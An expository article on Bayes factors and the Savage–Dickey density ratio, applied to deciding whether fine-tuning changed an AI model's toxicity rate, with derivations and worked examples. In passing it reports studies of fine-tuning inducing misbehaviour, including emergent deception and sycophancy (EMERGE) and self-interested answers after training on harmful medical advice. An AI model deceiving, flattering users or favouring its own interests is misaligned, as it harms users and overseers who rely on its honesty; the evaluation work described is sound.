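# Bayes factors and the Savage–Dickey ratio for testing whether fine-tuning changed an AI system's behaviour

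## What is compared, and the statistical terms needed

A Bayes factor is a ratio that measures how strongly a set of data favours one statistical hypothesis over another. Sometimes one hypothesis is a special case of the other. For example, "the rate stayed the same" is a special case of "the rate may have changed by some unknown amount, possibly zero". In such cases, the Savage–Dickey ratio gives the Bayes factor from a single analysis. It is the probability density of "no change" after the data are taken into account, divided by its density beforehand. Psychologists and linguists use both to judge whether an experiment supports the absence of an effect.

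Fine-tuning an AI model means training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually to add a skill, a language or a style. This can also change other behaviour unintentionally, and a developer who measures that behaviour before and after fine-tuning has to decide whether it changed.

### Six AI models before and after Dolly

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, faced that decision with six small open AI models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. All six had already gone through instruction-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned each of them again on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instruction-following records from the company Databricks with no intentionally toxic content. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small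 add-on, and made one pass through the data. In what follows, "base model" means the AI model before the fine-tuning in question, so here it means the instruction-tuned version. (Hawkins and colleagues keep the word for the stage before instruction-tuning.)

They then gave every AI model the same 2,400 prompts. A thousand came at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, and another thousand came from its entries rated above 0.75 for severe toxicity. The other 400 targeted race, age, gender and religion, with 100 prompts for each. Each AI model produced one output per prompt, of at most 50 tokens (word fragments), at temperature 0, so it always chose the most probable next token. A classifier scored each output from 0 to 1 for abusive speech against groups, and the researchers counted any output scoring above 0.5 as toxic.

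At temperature 0, a second run should give the same outputs as the first, so almost all the randomness in the "toxicity rate" comes from which prompts were included in the set. Many of those prompts are provocative, so a rate of 6% describes that particular mix and would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

| AI model | Toxic before | Toxic after Dolly | Implied counts out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
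| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6.3% | 5.8% | 150 → 140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.1% | 7.3% | 99 → 174 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 1.1% | 8.8% | 26 → 211 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.6% | 6.0% | 15 → 144 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5% | 6.6% | 84 → 159 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9% | 6.4% | 94 → 154 |

The percentages are the published ones. The counts are reconstructed by multiplying each subset's published rate by its number of prompts and adding the results, and they reproduce every published total. The paper is inconsistent in one place, giving the fall for Llama-2-7B as 0.1 percentage points in the text but 0.5 in the table (0.42 from the counts). The table is probably right, since the subset rates add up to it and the appendix repeats the 5.8%.

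Hawkins and colleagues compared each pair using the judge's raw scores rather than these counts. They assumed that each AI model's scores follow a t-distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails) and used Bayesian methods to estimate the difference between the two centres. They said they avoided an ordinary significance test because it is easy to collect enough outputs from generative AI models to make a negligible difference significant, and because cutting a continuous score at 0.5 discards information. Five of the six AI models showed a credible rise in toxicity. For Llama-2-7B, the error bar crossed zero, and the researchers wrote that they could not conclude there was a credible difference.

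The t-distribution in that analysis has heavy tails, so outlying scores don't move its estimated centre much. If most outputs score close to zero, the centre may reflect the harmless majority more than the toxic 6%. The verdict therefore concerns a related but different quantity from the rates in the table.

### What "no credible difference" leaves open

An error bar that crosses zero can mean either that the data support the claim that nothing changed or that there are too few data to tell.

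Llama-2-7B produced 150 toxic outputs before fine-tuning and 140 after. A simple calculation that treats every output as independent puts the change between about −1.8 and +0.9 percentage points with 95% probability. If the evaluation had used 240 prompts and found 15 toxic outputs before and 14 after, the range would widen to roughly −5 to +4 points. Both ranges include zero, so either evaluation would be reported as finding no significant change, but the smaller one could have missed a fall of two thirds in the toxicity rate, or a rise of a half.

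The same ambiguity arises in replication research. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) re-examined 15 effects from a large cancer biology project that had treated the original findings as null results. The project had counted a replication as successful if both the original and the replication were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met that criterion. When Pawel and colleagues instead required a Bayes factor of more than 3 in favour of "no effect" in both studies, only one did. They reported this Bayes factor as BF01, where values above 1 favour no effect, values below 1 favour an effect, and values close to 1 are little evidence either way. In one pair of non-significant studies, BF01 was 5 and 4.1, which is fair evidence that the effect was absent. In another non-significant pair, with tiny samples, it was 1/1.1 and 1/1.8, which is little evidence either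 way.

A Bayes factor can tell the two situations apart, but so can other tools. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a rule based on a tolerance around the null value. The rule accepts the null value for practical purposes if the 95% most credible values all lie within the tolerance, rejects it if they all lie outside, and otherwise leaves the matter undecided. With a tolerance of two points either way, the Llama-2-7B range above would count as no change, but with a tolerance of one point it would be undecided.

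The choice between these tools depends partly on which question one thinks should come first. Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I*, follow the statistician Harold Jeffreys in holding that one should ask whether an effect exists before asking how large it is, and they object that using an interval assumes that the effect exists. Hawkins and colleagues' worry about trivial differences is a reason to ask about size first, and a Bayes factor does not remove that worry. If the null hypothesis is a change of exactly zero, then with enough prompts a Bayes factor will also favour rejecting it when the difference is too small to matter.

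### The vocabulary, on the toxicity counts

A *statistical model* is a set of probability distributions proposed for the evaluation results. In a simple statistical model of the counts, each output of the base model is toxic with probability θ_B and each output of the fine-tuned model is toxic with probability θ_F, independently of all other outputs. The change in probability is δ = θ_F − θ_B. A careful analysis would also account for both AI models having answered the same prompts, which this simple version does not.

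The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data for given parameter values, treated as a function of those values. For the 150 toxic outputs of Llama-2-7B-chat, a rate of 6.25% gives a likelihood of about 0.034, and a rate of 5% gives about 0.0009. The data are therefore about forty times more probable at a rate of 6.25% than at 5%.

The *prior* is a probability distribution over the parameters that describes which values are plausible before the data are seen. Under a uniform prior on θ_B, a toxicity rate of 90% is as plausible as one of 6%. Hawkins and colleagues gave each mean score a standard normal prior, which puts about two thirds of its probability on values below 0 or above 1, where no average of the judge's scores can fall. With 2,400 scores, such a prior distorts an estimate very little, but it can distort a Bayes factor considerably. A Bayes factor depends on each statistical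 model's likelihood averaged over its prior, and prior probability on values that fit the data poorly lowers that average.

The *posterior* is the distribution over the parameters after observing the data, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. With a uniform prior, 150 toxic outputs in 2,400 give a posterior for θ_B centred at about 6.3%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) sample several outputs for each prompt and use the same calculation to get a separate posterior for each prompt's rate of a behaviour, such as how often an AI model refuses a given harmful request.

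The *marginal likelihood* is the probability that a whole statistical model gives the data once its parameters have been averaged out. *A default Bayesian hypothesis test for correlations and partial correlations* defines it as the integral of the likelihood over the prior:

p(data | M) = ∫ p(data | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Under a uniform prior, the integral is the same for every count from 0 to 2,400, so the probability of the base model's 150 toxic outputs is 1/2,401, or about 0.0004. This is far below 0.034, the probability at the best-fitting single rate, because most of the prior's weight is on rates that the data rule out.

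The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

BF01 = p(data | null model) / p(data | full model)

BF10 is the inverse of BF01. Multiplying the prior odds by BF01 gives the posterior odds. If BF01 for the Llama-2-7B counts were 5, someone who had thought "no change" and "some change" equally probable would now hold odds of 5 to 1 for no change, a probability of 83%.

One statistical model is *nested* in another if fixing a parameter of the larger one gives the smaller one. The full model here has two free rates. Fixing δ = 0 gives the null model, in which one common rate produced both the 150 and the 140.

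The nested objects are these two descriptions of the scores, not the two networks. Setting the LoRA add-on's weights to zero turns the fine-tuned network back into the base one, which looks like nesting, but those weights are known and certainly changed. The unknown quantities are the rates at which the two networks produce toxic text, and the null model concerns only those rates. It could be true even if the networks' wording differed on every prompt, or if they produced equally many toxic outputs on entirely different prompts.

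A *nuisance parameter* is a parameter that a statistical model needs but that is not being tested. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) describes nuisance parameters as parameters that the two statistical models share and that are "not of interest". For the toxicity counts, the nuisance parameter is the common rate. The null model needs a value near 6% for this rate to give 150 and 140 a probability, but whether the value is 5.8% or 6.2% has no bearing on whether fine-tuning changed anything.

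Finally, a parameter is *identifiable* if different values of it always give different distributions of the data. This study uses one judge throughout, so δ is identifiable. If the researchers had switched to a different classifier after fine-tuning, the second count would have depended on both the new AI model and the new judge. The same 140 could then have come from a safer AI model under a strict judge or a more toxic one under a lenient judge. Unlike the uncertainty from a small sample, this ambiguity would remain however many prompts the researchers used.

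### How researchers usually make the comparison

Researchers often compare AI models without a statistical test. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the model with the higher figure better. When researchers do quantify uncertainty, they mostly put an interval around the difference between models, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does for base and post-trained models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends working from the differences on each question rather than from two overall averages.

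Several studies use paired tests to compare base and fine-tuned models. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, compared six base models with 198 fine-tuned versions using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which work on the ranked sizes of paired differences. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) swapped the labels "base" and "fine-tuned" at random, 200,000 times, to see how often chance alone would match the observed gap. In the smallest model, that gap was a fall from 53.2% to 0.7% in the share of answers to Bangla exam questions that were mostly in English. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, computed paired uncertainty bands on 100 questions per language, but treated them as descriptive and based their claims on the raw effect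 sizes. Sequential tests, such as the one in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024), let an auditor check for a change in behaviour as the outputs arrive.

Of all these, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, comes closest to asking how much a null result can show. He sampled each AI model twice and compared the two samples to see how much apparent change is noise. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, about what chance predicts. When he found no change between two AI models, he also reported how large a change could have gone undetected. One of his results shows that a well-measured finding of no change can depend on the test setting. Kaplan fine-tuned the AI model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters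 harmful, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on correct advice only. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, its rate of acceptable answers on self-interest differed from the copy's by −1.2 points, with an interval from −3.2 to +1.4. With the same weights and reasoning switched off, the difference was −30.4 points. A Bayes factor computed from the answers given with reasoning on might well have favoured no change, but that conclusion would have been correct only for that setting.

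Searches of arXiv and the wider web in December 2026 found no published work that uses the Savage–Dickey ratio to compare an AI model before and after fine-tuning. Such an analysis may exist in an appendix that search engines do not reach, but it is not an established practice. *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* (2026) uses the ratio for a different purpose, to test whether pairs of variables in a network are independent given the other variables. The nearest case involving language models is *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026), which uses the models to measure word association and tests whether those measures affect people's reading times and a brain response called the N400.

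## How the Savage–Dickey ratio gives a Bayes factor

Suppose a developer has run the base model so often that its rate of bad outputs is effectively known to be 10%. Only the fine-tuned model's rate, θ_F, is uncertain. The null model fixes θ_F at 0.1, and the full model gives it a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The developer collects 20 outputs from the fine-tuned model, and 2 of them are bad.

One way to get the Bayes factor is to work out both marginal likelihoods. If the rate is still 10%, the probability of exactly 2 bad outputs in 20 is 0.285, by the binomial formula. Under the uniform prior the probability is 1/21, or 0.048, as it is for every other count. For k bad outputs in n, dividing one by the other gives

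BF01 = (n + 1) × C(n, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. Here BF01 is 21 × 0.285, or 6.0.

The Savage–Dickey ratio gives the same number from the full model alone. After updating the uniform prior on 2 bad and 18 good outputs, the posterior density of θ_F at 0.1 is 5.99. A density is probability per unit of the parameter, so it can exceed 1. The uniform prior has a density of 1, so the ratio of posterior to prior density is also 5.99. If 6 of the 20 outputs had been bad, the posterior density at 0.1 would have been 0.186, giving a BF10 of 5.4 in favour of a change.

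| Bad outputs in 20 | BF01 (no change) | BF10 (change) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 24 |

Two bad outputs is 10% of 20, so the Bayes factor of 6.0 is the strongest support for "no change" that 20 outputs can give under this prior. Five bad outputs are very weak evidence of a change, even though that is two and a half times the expected number. Even zero bad outputs slightly favours no change, because a 10% rate produces that result about 12% of the time, whereas the full model gives it a probability of 4.8%.

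*Bayesian hypothesis testing for psychologists* (Wagenmakers, Lodewyckx and colleagues, 2010) uses the same arithmetic to test whether someone who answers 9 of 10 true/false questions correctly was guessing. Both methods give a BF01 of 0.107.

### The derivation

The agreement is not a coincidence of the binomial formula. Let θ be the tested parameter, θ₀ its null value and ψ the nuisance parameters. Write p₀ for densities in the null model and p₁ for densities in the full model. Start from the ratio of marginal likelihoods:

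BF01 = ∫ p(data | θ₀, ψ) p₀(ψ) dψ / p₁(data)

Now assume that the null model's prior for the nuisance parameters is the one the full model has once θ is set to θ₀:

p₀(ψ) = p₁(ψ | θ₀)

This is Dickey's condition, and it is the only assumption in the proof beyond the nesting itself. It allows a substitution in the numerator:

BF01 = ∫ p(data | θ₀, ψ) p₁(ψ | θ₀) dψ / p₁(data)

Next, multiply the top and bottom by p₁(θ₀), the prior density of the tested parameter at its null value. In the numerator, p₁(ψ | θ₀) times p₁(θ₀) is the joint prior density p₁(θ₀, ψ):

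BF01 = ∫ p(data | θ₀, ψ) p₁(θ₀, ψ) dψ / [p₁(data) p₁(θ₀)]

By Bayes' theorem, likelihood times prior divided by marginal likelihood is the posterior. The integrand divided by p₁(data) is therefore the joint posterior density of θ₀ and ψ, and integrating over ψ leaves the posterior density of θ₀ alone:

BF01 = p₁(θ₀ | data) / p₁(θ₀)

StatProofBook's *Savage-Dickey density ratio for computing Bayes factors* gives the same proof in a slightly different order. The 20-output example has no ψ, so Dickey's condition holds automatically.

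The result dates from 1970, when Dickey and Lientz showed in *The Weighted Likelihood Ratio, Sharp Hypotheses about Chances* that the Bayes factor, which they called the "weighted likelihood ratio", equals a ratio of posterior to prior density that Leonard J. Savage had given in 1963. One of their applications was testing whether two binomial probabilities are equal. Dickey (1971), in *The Weighted Likelihood Ratio, Linear Hypotheses on Normal Location Parameters*, again credited Savage and extended the theory to normally distributed data. The ratio is attractive today mostly because software for fitting Bayesian models routinely produces draws from the posterior, whereas marginal likelihoods usually need a separate and more delicate calculation.

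The ratio of densities is only a Bayes factor, and the probability of the null hypothesis also depends on the prior odds. This resolves a difficulty that Marin and Robert (2010) describe in *On resolving the Savage-Dickey paradox*. The full model gives "exactly 10%" a probability of zero, yet the ratio seems to extract the probability of the null hypothesis from that model. A developer who thinks "no change" and "some change" equally likely has, in effect, a prior with half its probability in a lump at exactly 10% and the other half spread evenly from 0 to 1. After 2 bad outputs in 20, the lump holds 86% of the probability. *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?* (2026), a study of contact between social groups, used a prior with such a lump and noted that the Savage–Dickey ratio from the continuous part alone gives the same evidence.

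The Savage–Dickey ratio works only if the prior density at the null value is positive and finite. If the prior density is zero there, the posterior density is zero too, and the ratio becomes 0/0. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects* (2026) reports this problem with "non-local" priors, which researchers design to be zero at the null value. Even when the prior density is positive and finite, the Bayes factor depends heavily on its size. If the developer had ruled out rates above 50% in advance, the prior density at 0.1 would have been 2 instead of 1, the posterior density would hardly have changed, and BF01 would have been 3.0.

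### When the nuisance priors do not match

In most evaluations the base model's rate is also unknown, so Dickey's condition matters. It is easy to violate without noticing, although Wagenmakers and colleagues call it a reasonable assumption because the full model becomes the null model as the tested parameter approaches its null value.

Suppose a developer expects rates of around 10%, gives θ_B and θ_F independent beta priors with parameters 2 and 18 (mean 10%), and tests whether δ = θ_F − θ_B is zero. For the null model, the developer would naturally give the common rate the same beta prior. But the full model's prior for the common rate, given δ = 0, is narrower. Both rates have to take the same value, so its density is proportional to the original density squared, giving a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 35 and a mean of 7.9%. This mismatch would not arise with uniform priors,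 because the square of a flat density is also flat.

If each AI model produces 5 bad outputs in 20, the posterior density of δ at zero is 4.85 and the prior density is 5.02. The plain ratio is therefore 0.97, which is almost no evidence either way. The Bayes factor for the null model the developer intended is 2.5. Both are correct Bayes factors, but for different null models. They differ because the observed rate of 25% is high under either prior for the common rate, and the narrower prior fits it worse.

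Morey, Rouder and colleagues (2011), in *Using MCMC chain outputs to efficiently estimate Bayes factors*, point out that a Bayes factor compares the full model with one particular model in which θ = θ₀, rather than testing θ = θ₀ as such. Many such models are possible, and they differ in their priors on the nuisance parameters. Anyone who uses the plain ratio should therefore ask whether the null model it implies is the one they want to test. *A Generalization of the Savage-Dickey Density Ratio* (2020) likewise describes the prior that the plain ratio implies for the nuisance parameters as the drawback of the easier computation.

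If it is the wrong null model, a correction exists. Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman showed in 1995 that

BF01 = [p₁(θ₀ | data) / p₁(θ₀)] × E[ p₀(ψ) / p₁(ψ | θ₀) ]

where E is an average over p₁(ψ | θ₀, data), the full model's posterior for the nuisance parameters with θ held at θ₀. The bracket on the left is the plain ratio, which is the Bayes factor for the implied null model. Inside the average, p₀(ψ) is the prior the analyst intended for the nuisance parameters and p₁(ψ | θ₀) is the prior that the plain ratio implies. Their quotient is above 1 wherever the intended prior gives a value of ψ more weight. Averaging over the posterior makes the quotient count most at the values of ψ that the data support. When Dickey's condition holds, the quotient is 1 everywhere and the correction disappears.

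In the example, the quotient is about 2 when the common rate is 17% and about 8 when it is 25%. Its average is 2.6, and multiplying that by 0.97 gives the intended 2.5.

The corrected ratio requires a second round of sampling, with the tested parameter fixed at its null value. Marin and Robert derived an alternative that also needs two sets of draws, one from the full model's posterior and one from the posterior under a modified prior that makes θ and ψ independent. They compared it with the 1995 version on medical records of 332 women, testing whether a measure of family history helped to predict diabetes. The two methods varied by similar amounts over 100 repeats of 20,000 draws. Two established ways of estimating Bayes factors were more accurate than either.

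Heck (2019), in *A caveat on the Savage-Dickey density ratio*, found that the condition fails in a very common analysis, multiple regression with the Jeffreys–Zellner–Siow prior, which is a default in psychology. Under this prior, the standardised regression coefficients follow a multivariate Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. The coefficients are not independent, because they share an unknown scale. Learning that one is exactly zero makes a small scale more plausible, and so makes large values of the others less plausible.

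The intended null model drops the tested coefficient and gives the remaining ones a Cauchy prior again. The plain ratio instead implies a multivariate t prior for them, with lighter tails that depend on how many coefficients are tested. Heck writes, in a passage quoted in the Stan forum thread *Savage-Dickey method to test null (or other point hypotheses)*, that an earlier proposal to use the plain ratio for such regressions included a check of the tested coefficient's prior but not of the conditional prior for the rest.

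A developer could easily meet this case by regressing a judge's scores on whether the AI model had been fine-tuned and which category the prompt came from. The category coefficients would be nuisance parameters. With the default prior, the plain ratio for the fine-tuning coefficient would then be the Bayes factor for a null model that the developer had not chosen. Heck recommends using the generalised ratio instead.

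It is simpler to avoid the problem when choosing the priors. If the tested parameter is independent of the nuisance parameters in the full model's prior, fixing the tested parameter does not change the prior for the nuisance parameters, and the analyst can use that same prior in the null model. *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* meets the condition this way. A reply in the forum thread gives the same reason for trusting the ratio in brms, a package for Bayesian regression, where priors are usually independent.

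The independence has to be between the base rate and the change. In the example above, θ_B was independent of θ_F but not of δ, because a base rate of 1% leaves almost no room for a fall. A logistic regression would satisfy the condition if it had one coefficient for the base model's rate and another for the change, with independent priors on the two.

Statisticians disagree somewhat about how vague the nuisance priors may be. Wagenmakers and colleagues allow even improper priors, which spread over an infinite range and do not integrate to 1, arguing that the vagueness is present in both statistical models and cancels. In his blog post *Using MCMC output to efficiently estimate Bayes factors*, Christian Robert (Xi'an) accepts this for the simple t-test that Morey and colleagues study, but sees no reason for it to hold in every case, because independence has no clear meaning for an improper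 prior. A proper prior on the nuisance parameters avoids the dispute and is easy to supply for a rate between 0 and 1.

### Marin and Robert's objection

Marin and Robert argue that Dickey's condition is, strictly speaking, "mathematically void", and so not an ordinary assumption that a given pair of priors meets or fails.

Their argument starts from the fact that a density determines probabilities only through the areas under it. If we raise the density of the uniform prior on θ_F from 1 to 100 at exactly 0.1 and leave it unchanged everywhere else, every interval of rates keeps the same probability, because a single point has no width. In measure theory, the mathematical basis of probability, the two functions are therefore versions of the same prior.

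The same freedom extends to p₁(ψ | θ₀). The null value is a single point, chosen before the data arrive, so one can define the conditional density there to be anything. The choice of version determines whether Dickey's condition holds, but it doesn't change the full model's prior distribution. The derivation above also needs particular versions of the joint prior density and of the posterior density at θ₀. Marin and Robert conclude that the identity is a tautology because one can always pick versions that make it hold.

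Marin and Robert illustrate this with a single observation x from a normal distribution with mean ψ and variance θ, where the null hypothesis is θ = 1. Given θ, the mean has a normal prior centred on zero with variance θ, and θ has a standard prior for variances. With the usual density formulas and x = 4, the prior density at θ = 1 is 0.368 and the posterior density is 0.085. Their ratio is 0.23, which agrees with the ratio of the marginal likelihoods. Marin and Robert then set both densities at θ = 1 to 100, which changes neither distribution but makes the Savage–Dickey ratio 1.

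The Bayes factor is still 0.23, because it is a ratio of two integrals and changing a function at one point does not change its integral. The objection therefore applies to the shortcut and to how textbooks state its condition, not to Bayes factors in general.

In practice, using continuous densities avoids this problem. If a distribution has a density that is continuous around θ₀, the heights nearby determine its height at θ₀, so it cannot suddenly jump to 100 there. The ratio can then also be interpreted without densities at single points. In the 20-output example, the uniform prior gives θ_F a 2% chance of lying between 9% and 11%, and the posterior after 2 bad outputs gives it an 11.9% chance. The posterior probability divided by the prior probability is 5.97. As the interval shrinks around 10%, this quotient approaches 5.99, and redefining a density at a single point cannot change it.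 *An encompassing prior generalization of the Savage-Dickey density ratio* (2010) uses the same kind of quotient, dividing posterior by prior proportions, to test hypotheses that confine a parameter to a range.

Marin and Robert's repair has much the same effect. They require Bayes' theorem to hold at the null value, whereas the usual definition allows exceptions at isolated points. In their example, setting the prior density at θ = 1 to 100 then forces the posterior density there to be 23, so the ratio is still 0.23. Cameron (2013), in *A Generalized Savage-Dickey Ratio*, accepts that the identity is tautological but adds, following Marin and Robert, that a prior in which θ and ψ are independent partly removes the ambiguity. Under such a prior, the obvious conditional density for ψ at θ₀ is the one it has at every other value of θ.

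Even when conditional densities are required to be continuous, a single hypothesis can correspond to more than one of them. This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) gives an example with two independent standard normal variables, X₁ and X₂, where the goal is to find the distribution of X₁ given that the two are equal. The same event can be expressed as a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1. Conditioning on the difference gives a continuous density for X₁ that is highest at zero, while conditioning on the ratio gives a continuous density that equals zero there.

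*The lion in the attic* (2020) argues that the paradox does not usually cause problems in Bayesian statistics, because analysts condition on a value of a variable they have already named, which removes the ambiguity. Trésor and Lukashchuk agree that such a choice is needed but want it stated openly as part of the statistical model, because probability theory does not determine it.

"No change" after fine-tuning is an event of this kind, since it can mean a difference of 0 between the rates or a ratio of 1. In the example with 5 bad outputs in 20 from each AI model, the plain Savage–Dickey ratio is 0.97 if the developer measures change as a difference and 2.0 if they measure it as a ratio, because each choice implies its own prior for the common rate. With the Verdinelli–Wasserman correction, both come to 2.5. The corrected figure depends only on the priors the developer wrote down for the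 two statistical models, so developers can best treat Dickey's condition as a reminder to write down both priors.

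## Comparing two unknown rates, before and after fine-tuning

The rates that Hawkins and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B imply 150 toxic outputs in 2,400 before fine-tuning and 140 after. Both underlying rates are uncertain, so the full model needs a prior on θ_B as well as on θ_F.

A common default gives each rate its own uniform prior between 0 and 1. It comes from a 1974 paper by Gunel and Dickey on tables of counts. Jamil, Ly and colleagues (2016) set out the resulting tests, with computer code, in *Default “Gunel and Dickey” Bayes factors for contingency tables*. Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018) applied the default to clinical trials in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, using the free statistics program JASP. They describe it as treating every combination of the two rates as equally likely, and add that an analyst with relevant experience can supplement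 it with a more informative prior. The calculations below start from this default and treat all 4,800 outputs as independent, ignoring for now that both AI models answered the same prompts.

### The closed form

Let k_B and k_F be the numbers of toxic outputs, and n_B and n_F the numbers of outputs. In the full model each count has its own uniform prior, so every count from 0 to n is equally probable:

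p(data | full model) = 1 / [(n_B + 1)(n_F + 1)]

In the null model a single rate θ produces both counts. With a uniform prior on θ,

p(data | null model) = C(n_B, k_B) × C(n_F, k_F) × ∫ θ^(k_B + k_F) (1 − θ)^(n_B + n_F − k_B − k_F) dθ

The integral equals 1 / [(n_B + n_F + 1) × C(n_B + n_F, k_B + k_F)]. Dividing the second marginal likelihood by the first gives

BF01 = [(n_B + 1)(n_F + 1) / (n_B + n_F + 1)] × [C(n_B, k_B) × C(n_F, k_F) / C(n_B + n_F, k_B + k_F)]

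The second bracket is the hypergeometric probability that exactly 150 of the 290 toxic outputs would land in the first pile if someone shuffled all 4,800 outputs and dealt them into two piles of 2,400. This probability is 0.0402. The first bracket is 1,201, so BF01 is about 48. A tie, with 145 toxic outputs on each side, would have raised it only to 58.

The Bayes factor of 48 also follows from taking the counts in order. Given 150 toxic outputs from the base model, the null model predicts a similar count from the fine-tuned one and assigns 140 a probability of 2.0%. Under the full model, the base model's outputs provide no information about θ_F, so all 2,401 possible counts remain equally likely and 140 has a probability of 0.04%.

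The Savage–Dickey ratio gives the same result. The two rates have independent uniform priors, so their difference δ has a triangular prior density that peaks at 1 when δ = 0. The posterior for δ is approximately normal, with a mean of −0.42 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.69 points. With rates measured from 0 to 1, the posterior density at zero is about 48, so the Bayes factor is about 48 in favour of no change.

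For Gemma-2-2B-IT, which went from 15 toxic outputs to 144, the same formula gives a BF10 of about 10^25, which is too large for any reasonable change of prior to overturn. Phi-3.5-mini had the smallest of the five credible rises, from 94 to 154, and its BF10 is about 35.

An evaluation much weaker than the one for Llama-2-7B can also appear to give strong support for "no change". With 240 prompts, 15 toxic outputs before fine-tuning and 14 after, BF01 is 18. One common set of labels calls anything above 10 strong evidence, yet an evaluation of that size could easily miss a large change. BF01 is high because the full model predicts results near the base rate poorly. If the base model's rate is 6.25%, the full model's uniform prior on θ_F gives an 87.5% probability that fine-tuning at least doubled that rate.

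### The same counts on four scales

A developer could reasonably measure the change as the difference θ_F − θ_B, the ratio θ_F / θ_B, or the log odds ratio, log[θ_F / (1 − θ_F)] − log[θ_B / (1 − θ_B)]. Another option is (θ_F − θ_B) / (1 − θ_B), which is the change in the rate of bad behaviour as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used the fourth measure in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The paper introduced EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned eight open-weight AI models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, before and after. They reported each change as a share of headroom because the behaviours have very different base rates, and a behaviour that is already common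 has less room to increase. For deception, the base rates ran from 46% to 70%. Gemma-4-31B's average headroom score for deception was 0.425, which would mean a rise of 23 percentage points from the lower of those rates and 13 points from the higher. The raw differences are in an appendix.

EMERGE gives bootstrap intervals for its aggregate scores but does not compute Bayes factors. Bayes factors computed with the plain Savage–Dickey ratio would depend heavily on the choice of scale. The table uses the Llama-2-7B counts, with the same uniform priors and the same posterior throughout.

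| Scale of change | Prior density at no change | Posterior density at no change | Plain ratio | Implied prior for the common rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | 1 | 48.3 | 48 | Beta(1,1) |
| Log odds ratio | 1/6 | 2.75 | 16.5 | Beta(2,2) |
| Ratio of rates | 1/2 | 2.93 | 5.9 | Beta(2,1) |
| Share of headroom | 1/2 | 45.4 | 91 | Beta(1,2) |

Switching from fractions to percentage points, or taking the logarithm of the ratio, doesn't change the Bayes factor, because it multiplies the prior and posterior densities at the null value by the same factor, which cancels. Switching between the four scales in the table can change the Bayes factor, because converting one to another requires knowing the base rate.

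The last column can be explained using a square with θ_B along one side and θ_F along the other, where the diagonal represents "no change". Conditioning on "no change" means taking a thin strip around the diagonal and letting it shrink. The shape of the strip depends on the scale used to measure the change.

If the strip contains all pairs whose difference is within a small tolerance, it has the same width everywhere, and the common rate keeps its uniform prior. Suppose instead that it contains all pairs whose ratio is within 1% of 1. It then extends 0.5 percentage points either side of a rate of 50%, but only 0.06 points either side of a rate of 6%. Because the strip narrows to zero width at a rate of zero, most of its area lies at high rates, however thin it becomes. The implied prior for the common rate θ is proportional to the strip's width, and therefore to θ, which makes it a Beta(2,1)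 distribution.

The same reasoning applies to the log odds ratio and headroom scales. Near the diagonal, a small difference d between the rates changes the log odds by about d / [θ(1 − θ)], so a fixed tolerance on the log odds ratio gives a strip whose width is proportional to θ(1 − θ). This strip tapers at both ends, and the implied prior is Beta(2,2). The same difference is a fraction d / (1 − θ) of the headroom, so a fixed tolerance on that scale gives a strip whose width is proportional to 1 − θ. This strip tapers only at 1, and the implied prior is Beta(1,2). In general, if the full model's prior density is p₁(θ_B, θ_F) and the strip's relative width is w(θ), the implied prior is proportional to p₁(θ, θ) × w(θ).

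These priors differ in how much probability they give to a low common rate. The probability that the rate is below 10% is 10% under the uniform prior, 2.8% under Beta(2,2), 1% under Beta(2,1) and 19% under Beta(1,2). The observed rate is about 6%, so each null model gains or loses support depending on how much weight its prior puts near that value.

The headroom row shows how misleading this can be. When the base rate is 6%, headroom is 94% of the scale, so the estimated change is almost the same in either unit: −0.42 percentage points or −0.44% of headroom. The posterior density at zero also hardly changes. BF01 nearly doubles because the prior density at zero halves. That prior density is an average over every possible base rate, including rates near 100%, where there is almost no headroom.

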